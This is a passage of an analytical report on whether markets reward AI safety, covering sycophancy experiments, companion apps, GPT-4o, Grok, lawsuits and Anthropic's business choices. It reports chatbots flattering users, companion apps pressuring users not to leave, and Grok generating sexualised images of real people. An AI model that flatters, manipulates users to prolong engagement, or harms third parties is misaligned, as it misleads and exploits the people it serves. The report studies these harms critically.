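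Margolis and colleagues found one clear exception to the weak overall pattern: companies tended to suffer financially after the public learned of their misdeeds. How much they suffer seems to depend on whom they wronged. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies accused of misreporting their finances. The companies lost over 7.5 times as much from damaged reputations as from legal penalties, because investors, lenders and business partners no longer trusted them. Pollution, by contrast, mostly harms people who are not the company's customers. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so damaged reputations added almost nothing to their losses.

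## Do users of AI chatbots reward safer ones?

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, can strengthen a delusion or encourage someone to act on a bad idea. Most of this harm falls on the user, who can switch to another chatbot in minutes, so competition is more likely to correct it than to correct harm to third parties. But competition can correct it only if users notice the flattery and dislike it.

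### Do people prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 leading models thousands of descriptions of what people had done or planned to do, and the models approved 49% more often than human advisers. Some descriptions came from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

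The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those who received approval were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly and trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

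Participants often described the flattering chatbot as fair or objective. Customers who mistake flattery for honest advice have no reason to look for a more honest chatbot, just as guests who don't notice a hotel's extra charges have no reason to switch hotels.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they show that people prefer a supportive chatbot to a critical one, but not that they prefer a flattering one to a balanced one, which would be more surprising. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled versions of the same model, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no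 more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who talked to the sycophantic version became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who talked to the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). People dropped out of each group at similar rates, but the researchers were paying them to continue, so the dropout rates are a poor measure of which version people would choose to keep using.

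The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some first consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported what the user was already inclined to do. The instructions increased this to 77%.

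People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later task, although the second difference was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies. All were sycophantic, but sycophancy had not increased since 2024.

These findings are compatible if people like a moderate amount of flattery and today's chatbots already supply about that much. Companies would then have no commercial reason to increase or reduce it. Conlon and Schwardmann did not offer a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so their experiment can't show what a company would lose by switching to one. The other two studies suggest that it would lose some users, at least among people who want personal advice.

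A company might be able to accept this loss. Nearly half of the people who tried all three versions preferred the neutral or the challenging one, which is a large market for a frank chatbot. Quality also mattered more than flattery. Participants in the decision experiment were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use the newer of two OpenAI models again than the older one, a difference almost four times the effect of the extra sycophancy. A company with a clearly better model could probably make it franker and still gain users.

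### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some apps sell companionship. Replika offers a single artificial friend or partner, while Character.AI offers millions of invented characters. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what such apps do when a user tries to leave. They had an AI model play the user, chatting briefly with each of six apps and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app.

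In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It specialises in mental wellness and is owned by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. Companion apps can therefore work without manipulation, and companies choose whether to use it.

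De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect on 1,161 people, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and people could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
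|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm in a role-played refusal | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. The more forceful replies made people angry, and some stayed to complain. Enjoyment did not explain the longer chats. Of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

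If users act on their stated intentions, they would therefore punish a company for crude manipulation. But people stayed longest after the hint, and it did not measurably increase their intention to quit. A company that tested all five replies on its users would soon learn to drop the pleas and keep the hint. This fits Hanson and Kysar's prediction that competition will select whatever exploits people's weaknesses.

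The gain per conversation is small, however. Between 11.5% and 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined included a goodbye, so if each hint adds 82 seconds, the hints lengthen the average conversation by only 9 to 19 seconds. An app would lose little by dropping them, yet most of the apps had not done so, which suggests that users put little pressure on the apps.

### OpenAI and GPT-4o

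In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check.

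Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later, after users had complained publicly and mocked the model's praise.

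The episode fits the experiments. Users preferred the update in a short test, but many disliked flattery once it became obvious. Their complaints got the worst of it corrected within days, a better result than the cigarette market produced in decades. But OpenAI later promised to block a launch even when user tests look good, which amounts to admitting that those tests can reward the wrong behaviour.

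Withdrawing the flattering version of GPT‑4o did no visible harm to OpenAI's business. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a billion by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. The flattering version was available too briefly for anyone to know whether ChatGPT would have grown faster with it.

Even without the update, GPT-4o was still known for its warm, people-pleasing style. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many paying customers objected that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate it.

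OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates support for the model, because the company had restored it only for paying subscribers and most users could not choose it. If one user in twenty pays, as press reports suggested in 2025, the same number of people would be 2% of subscribers. That is still a small group, and OpenAI could disappoint it without losing many customers. The company also said that the protests had shaped the personality of GPT-5's successors, so these customers had some influence over the models everyone else received.

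A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, concluded that OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT in 2025 had increased usage but put some users at risk. OpenAI replied that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

In October 2025, after OpenAI had made the chatbot safer, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's account, which relies on four employees. Turley's message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

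This is the clearest sign that a leading AI company thought protection was driving users away. Turley may have been wrong about the cause, since he also said OpenAI faced its strongest competition ever, and people may have left for better models. But if the strong version of the claim that safety pays is true, a safer chatbot should have helped OpenAI against its competitors.

### Character.AI closes its chats to teenagers

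In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected to lose some teenage users as a result.

This was a costlier measure than removing a flattering update, because it took away minors' main reason to use the app. But Character.AI said that minors were less than 10% of its users, and they probably brought in an even smaller share of its revenue, since teenagers are less likely to pay. The true share of minors may have been higher, because the company relied largely on the ages that users gave. Like CVS when it stopped selling cigarettes, Character.AI could close off one part of its business and keep the rest.

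It also acted under heavy legal and political pressure. Megan Garcia had sued in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of the app's characters, and other families had then sued too. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with several families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The ban therefore shows how a company responds to lawsuits and proposed legislation, and is weak evidence of what its customers wanted.

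Adults' reactions to an earlier restriction suggest that they can strongly oppose protective measures. Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, after the Italian regulator raised concerns about children. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief. Within weeks, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

### Grok and the people in the pictures

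In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

xAI's first restriction, on 9 January 2026, was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, which turned the disputed feature into a reason to subscribe. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. X then said that it would stop Grok editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

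Users did not desert Grok. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that its share of the American chatbot market rose from about 14% in December to almost 18% in January. The scandal may have attracted people who wanted to make such images, but the rise doesn't show this, because Grok's share had been growing quickly for a year and X promotes the chatbot to its own users. xAI also announced $20 billion of new funding on 6 January, though investors had probably committed much of the money before the scandal.

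Most of the victims were third parties who had not asked Grok for anything, and some customers wanted the feature that caused the harm. Nearly all the pressure that made xAI change course came from governments.

### Lawsuits as a counterweight

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court-ordered changes to the product, civil penalties and damages.

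OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. That August, it had also launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company wants policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Like Conor Grant's call for a level playing field in gambling, this suggests that the company has some doubt that protecting users wins customers by itself.

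The lawsuits may still make harming users expensive. Florida sued OpenAI in June, British Columbia followed in September, and dozens of private cases are pending. The group of states that sued in October is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, but Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, treats its suit as part of the same campaign, which has moved from social media to AI.

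Legal penalties are a stronger deterrent for chatbot developers than they were for tobacco companies, partly because lawsuits have come sooner. Florida sued less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas American states first sued cigarette companies 44 years after strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer.

Chatbots also leave a written record. Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, could quote his conversations with ChatGPT in their complaint. Smokers had no comparable record of the harm a particular cigarette did. Lawyers still have to prove that the conversations caused the death, and a person in despair may have had many other reasons for suicide.

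Parents' lawsuits seem to have influenced OpenAI, which introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. In *Why AI Companies Are Morally More Guilty Than Social Media?*, the law professor Gaia Bernstein argues that companies promised safeguards after Garcia's case without doing anything meaningful, and that competition is making general chatbots behave more like companions. The Code Orange memo supports her point about competition, but her claim that companies did nothing meaningful was too sweeping once Character.AI had closed its open-ended chats to minors.

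### What subscriptions and advertisements reward

How much a company loses by protecting people who overuse its chatbot depends partly on how the chatbot makes money. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent to answer. The company makes $17 from someone who sends 300 messages a month. Someone who sends 3,000 costs it $30, so it loses $10. If the company could persuade that heavy user to send half as many messages and keep subscribing, it would make $5.

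Advertising reverses this. If the chatbot is free and advertisers pay 1.5 cents per message, the light user brings in $1.50 a month and the heavy user $15. The company then loses money whenever a heavy user takes a break, just as Facebook lost money when researchers hid toxic posts.

Heavy users can make flat-fee plans unprofitable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. Anthropic introduced weekly limits later that year, after some subscribers had run its coding tool around the clock. These limits control costs and do not target people who are coming to harm, but they show that a chatbot provider can profit from restraining its heaviest users, which a betting company rarely can.

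This advantage has limits. The company still wants the heavy user to renew, and emotional attachment encourages that. Costs per message also tend to fall. At a fifth of a cent per message, the person who sends 3,000 messages costs $6 and is profitable again. Subscriptions had not removed OpenAI's interest in frequent use either, since it set its target for daily users before it sold any advertisements. Frequent users are more likely to start paying, and investors value growth.

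Companion apps often combine subscriptions with other charges. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) found that some were developing ways to charge for interaction, such as limiting how much dialogue people get. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) describes how Replika shows the user's companion behind its subscription screens and has it express pleasure when the user buys something. A company that charges a lonely person for each additional conversation has an incentive much closer to a casino's than a company that charges a flat fee does.

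In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers and said it does not optimise for the time people spend using it. The same month, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of advertisements, arguing that they would create a motive to keep people talking. It promoted this promise during the Super Bowl, evidently thinking that some users would value it. But Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so it gave up less advertising income than a company with ChatGPT's audience would have.

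#### Closer to gambling or to social media?

A flat fee also limits how much a company can earn from one person. If every subscriber pays $20 a month, the heaviest 1% of users supply 1% of revenue, compared with more than a third in British online betting. If a chatbot company encourages a dependent subscriber to seek help and that person cancels, it loses $240 a year, while a betting company could lose thousands of pounds. Protecting the most vulnerable users should therefore be much cheaper for a subscription chatbot than for a bookmaker, provided the measures don't annoy everyone else. A free chatbot funded by advertising is closer to social media.

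People mostly use chatbots alone, so leaving ChatGPT doesn't cut them off from friends the way leaving Instagram does. They lose only its record of their past conversations and perhaps a familiar personality. A safer chatbot can therefore win customers one at a time, even if their friends don't switch. But people who dislike its safeguards can leave just as easily, including for models they run on their own computers, where no company can intervene.

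## Do business customers and rivals push AI developers to spend on safety?

Businesses should be better than individual users at rewarding a safe AI model. Many employ security staff who test software before the company buys it, and a firm whose chatbot leaks medical records may have to pay for the damage. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sells mainly to businesses and has built its reputation on safety, so it is the strongest case for the claim that safety pays in AI.

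### How Anthropic grew

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to almost $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). It made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, between April and June. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, but costs jumped and the company returned to an operating loss.

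Spending on safety has not stopped Anthropic from growing, but it may not have caused the growth. Anthropic has presented itself as a safety company since 2021, so its reputation for safety can't easily explain why revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025. Its models changed much more in those years, especially in how well they wrote code. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) offers a third explanation, attributing the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

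Safety and quality may also work together. A bank might consider only suppliers it trusts and then choose the one with the best model. In that case, Anthropic needed both trust and the better model, and an equally trusted rival would have gained as much from a better model.

The third quarter gives a rough test, because Anthropic's growth slowed while its reputation for safety stayed much the same. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second, then 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to model quality, saying that people disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted anyway, but if he is right, customers who trusted Anthropic still moved some of their spending when a competitor had a better product.

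### What Anthropic's principles have cost

Anthropic lost a customer through its best-known act of restraint, which was refusing to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose. It refused because those purposes would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk".

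Anthropic sued over the label, and in August a district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company for its views. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers may delay buying, not buy at all or demand extra protections in their contracts.

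Anthropic's direct loss was small, because its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of what the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. The label could lose the company more, because it puts pressure on defence contractors to stop using Claude too. The refusal did the military little harm, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Some members of the public rewarded Anthropic, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But consumers are the smaller part of Anthropic's business, and nobody has shown that companies bought more because of the refusal.

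Anthropic warns investors of political risks beyond the Pentagon, saying its positions on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists possible consequences, including investigations and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic says it still expects to keep speaking out.

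A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that something will go wrong, because companies have to list anything that might. But in June 2026 the government showed how quickly it could take away a developer's income. Anthropic had said in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly. Two months later it released Fable, a version with safeguards, and someone soon found a way around them. The government then barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and to comply, Anthropic had to switch them off for every customer (Thompson, 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*).

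A penalty that arrives within days deters far more than a lawsuit that takes a decade. But it isn't clear that this penalty fell on the least careful company. Anthropic said the trick had exposed only minor weaknesses that other public models could find without it. If officials single out the developer that talks most about danger, its rivals may learn to say less about the dangers of their own models.

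Anthropic's ownership also complicates the test. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the board. Like the government that owns the betting company Paf, they can accept lower profits. So when Anthropic does something costly, its managers may be doing it because they think it is right, not because they expect it to pay.

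### A safeguard that customers disliked

The clearest evidence of how much business customers value safety comes from a change in how long Anthropic keeps their data. Many companies had bought Claude on "zero data retention" terms, which meant Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June 2026, it began keeping both for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The change did not affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored for safety purposes.

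The rule made sense as a way to catch attacks that hackers split into dozens of harmless-looking requests and spread over several accounts. A program that deletes each request after checking it will miss the pattern, but one that can search a month of records may find it. Some of this monitoring protects the customer, for example when a thief steals an employee's login, but much of it protects other people, such as the targets of a cyberattack.

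Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers generally understood the value of keeping data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models on those terms. A law firm has to protect its clients' secrets, and a bank that hands data to another company may need to notify its own customers and change their contracts.

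Competition made the customers' objection harder for Anthropic to ignore. On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system meant to spot misuse across many interactions without seeing customers' prompts (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). About two weeks later Anthropic announced a redesign developed with more than 100 customers. Willing describes this as backing away after customers pushed back (*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026).

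Under the redesign, the records can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic's software still searches them for signs of serious misuse but sends any warning to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though the customer pays for the storage. The customer also has to find people to investigate the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

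Mowshowitz lists the retention rule as one cause of the weak third quarter. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the rule cost, but each percentage point of growth that quarter was worth about $116 million, so even a small effect on growth would have been expensive.

This episode partly supports the claim that safety pays. When customers complained about the safeguard, Anthropic redesigned it into a version they would accept rather than abandoning it. Several large companies say the redesign will let them use AI for sensitive work that was previously off limits. Competition rewarded whichever developer could make the same protection less burdensome for its customers.

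But the protection became weaker in two ways. First, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until the new system was ready. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that customers could keep the data on their own servers from 23 November, almost 12 weeks after the announcement. Until then, by Anthropic's own reasoning, slow attacks through those customers' accounts were harder to detect. Second, the redesign relies on each customer to act on warnings about its own staff. A bank will want to know about a stolen password, but it has less reason to act quickly on a warning if the likely victim is someone unconnected to the bank.

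The customers focused most on the part of safety that protected them. They wanted confidentiality, which Anthropic's first version of the safeguard reduced in order to protect other people as well.

### Taking hacking skills out of a model

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot later let anyone download the model. People who run a model on their own computers can strip out its refusals, and the developer can't monitor them, so leaving a skill out of training is one of the few protections that might last.

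Moonshot gave up some performance that customers would pay for, since the skills used to break into a network also help to defend it. But the loss was modest. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) shows Kimi K3.1 Pro leading the models that anyone can download on one independent index in early December, so Moonshot held its position despite the measure.

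Removing the material also did not make the world safer than it was before the release, because the new model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. A developer can sincerely make each product less dangerous than it might have been and still sell a more dangerous product every year.

### Who pays for safer training?

Most business customers use a developer's model to build their own products, so several companies can share the cost of making it safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates how much each company would spend if all cared only about profit. The paper uses the example of travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots run on the same AI model. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty.

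The model has four steps. The AI provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each client firm over the fee for access. Each firm decides how much extra training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, but each additional example helps less than the one before. If *N* is the total amount of training behind a firm's chatbot, the firm wants to minimise

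*L*/*N*^*β* + *λN*

Here *L* is the profit it would lose to accidents with one unit of training, *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents, and *λ* is the cost of each unit. The best amount of training is *N* = (*βL*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

Suppose a unit is a thousand training examples and costs £1,000, *L* is £400,000 and *β* is 1. The firm then does best with 20,000 examples, which cost £20,000 and leave £20,000 of accident costs. Halving or doubling the training would raise the total from £40,000 to £50,000. If the provider's own training already does as much for the firm as 15,000 examples, the firm adds only 5,000.

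#### Why client firms may do more than suits the industry

A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can cut prices and take customers from other agencies. The agency gains from this, but the industry as a whole does not, because other agencies lose those customers. Each agency therefore trains its chatbot more than it would if the agencies acted together to maximise their joint profit.

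With ten firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), an accident costs the firm that has it four times as much profit as it costs the industry. In the example, the industry would prefer *L* to count as £100,000, which would mean 10,000 training examples, so competition doubles spending on safety by raising the number to 20,000.

Spending more than the amount that maximises industry profit is not necessarily wasteful. Tsoy also calculates the amount that is best for firms and their customers together, counting the benefit of lower prices. In the same scenario, that amount is about 19,000 examples, almost exactly what competition produces. The right amount could be higher still, because this figure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers beyond what firms end up paying for.

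#### Why the provider may do too little

Training by the provider can save more than it costs, because it improves every client's chatbot at once. Suppose the provider could spend £5 million on training that would save ten client firms £1 million each, or £10 million in total. But the provider has to spend the money before it bargains with the clients. If its bargaining power lets it collect 40% of what they save, it would recover only £4 million and lose £1 million, so it does not do the training.

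Together, the clients would be willing to pay more to have the work done, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to offer the provider more than its own fee. A moderate legal minimum for the provider's training can therefore raise the industry's profit as well as safety, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model also predicts that a provider charging by use will spend less on safety than one charging a flat subscription. When clients pay for each use, a higher fee makes every sale more expensive, so they use the model less. The provider then recovers a smaller share of what its training saves them, about a third instead of 40% with the ten firms above. Anthropic earned 83% of its 2025 revenue from charges based on use.

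This supports the weak version of the claim, since firms in the model pay for a good deal of safety without any law requiring it. It can't support the strong version, because the main model has a single provider, so it can't show whether a careful provider would take clients from a careless one. In the model, training also never makes the product less useful, unlike the data-retention rule or the material that Moonshot removed.

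### Harms too large to price

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more training. A travel agency can count its chatbot's mistakes, estimate what each one costs and decide how many to prevent, but nobody can do this for a pandemic started with a model's help. No such pandemic has happened, its likelihood doesn't rise steadily with the number of questions people ask, and most of its victims would have no connection with the developer.

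The developer couldn't pay for such a disaster either. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on removing the danger, although doing so would leave society as a whole $30 billion better off.

Insurance could in principle correct this, since an insurer that might have to pay the whole $5 trillion would charge careless developers more. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the company for writing at such length about what investors might lose and saying little about the risks to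 everyone else. That focus follows from securities law, but it also matches the company's financial incentive, which is to avoid losses to investors more than harm to others.

Developers do spend money to prevent these harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These safeguards annoy few paying customers, since hardly anyone has an honest reason to ask for such help. The companies also had to consider regulators and their own staff.

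Delay is more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how competition can push developers to cut back on testing and safeguards to release models quickly. Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how much a delay could cost. If a month of extra testing pushed back all the later growth of a company growing 47% a quarter, or about 14% a month, by a month, its revenue at any later date would be about 12% lower. That is $2 billion in a quarter like the third of 2026. Few delays would set back everything a company sells, but a developer that expects to grow this fast has a strong reason to avoid them.

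Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core strategy is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this doesn't succeed. Slowing down would hurt the company itself, while any harm from a mistake would fall mostly on third parties.

### From promises to pause to calls for a common pace

Anthropic once promised to bear that cost. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities and said that the company would pause training if a model crossed one before adequate safeguards were ready. The promise tests the strong version of the claim because it was voluntary and keeping it could have been enormously expensive.

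In February 2026 Anthropic changed the policy to treat its main safety objectives as public goals instead of firm commitments, and to attach more conditions to some decisions to delay. *Longitudinal review*, a page by critics of the company, calls this "policy drift under competitive pressure". Anthropic's own explanation is similar. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to promise to stop alone if competitors were racing ahead.

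Kaplan's argument is reasonable if the rivals are less careful, because a pause would then give them the lead. But it also suggests that safety does little to win customers. If it did, a company that paused to make its model safer could expect to win them back, and would have less to fear from acting alone.

The change doesn't prove that Anthropic cares only about profit, since it refused the Pentagon's terms in the same month. But that refusal put at risk a contract the company could easily afford to lose, while with a long pause it might have lost its place among the leading developers. Anthropic seems willing to accept moderate losses for its principles but not to risk being left behind.

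If no developer will slow down alone, developers might agree to slow down together. People who called for this in September 2026 spoke of "pacing the frontier". Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion if both release a model now, and $9 billion if both wait three months. If only one waits, it earns $4 billion and the other earns $14 billion. Each earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, even though waiting together would cost each only $1 billion and give both time for testing.

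According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it thinks the rest of the proposal has to apply to the whole industry. Grant said much the same about gambling limits, and Meta accepted its strictest limits for teenagers only if its competitors did too.

A voluntary agreement to slow down would be fragile, because it would have to include developers in other countries, such as Moonshot, and the temptation to break it would grow with the lead a cheat could gain. It would also protect the public only if someone outside the industry could check what the developers did with the extra time. The large cigarette companies had a truce, and they used it to avoid competing over health.

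### Does a careful leader raise everyone's standards?

The best argument for Anthropic's strategy is that the company can influence other developers only by being one of the leaders. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety policies within eight months of Anthropic's first one, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. California made them compulsory for large developers from January 2026, little more than two years after Anthropic voluntarily published its first.

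The data-retention dispute can also be read this way. OpenAI told Axios that it too needs some context over time to detect misuse, because a single prompt often doesn't reveal it. The two competitors agreed on what they had to detect and competed to detect it less intrusively. This is closer to Amodei's "race to the top" than anything in gambling is, although OpenAI may have been working on its system before Anthropic introduced its rule.

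Critics reply that a policy document is easy to copy and revise. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic loosened its own promise ten months later. When developers watch each other this closely, they can copy lower standards as easily as higher ones. Governments also organised the Seoul summit and passed the Californian law, so fear of regulation explains the spread of these policies at least as well as fear of losing customers.

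Another criticism is that Anthropic has to stay ahead of its rivals to lead them. Every capable model it releases gives them a reason to hurry, whatever its intentions. Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety makes it feel free to favour its business aggressively, because anything that strengthens the company seems to serve the mission. On that view, Mythos is a typical case, since it was too dangerous for the public in April and on sale with safeguards in June.

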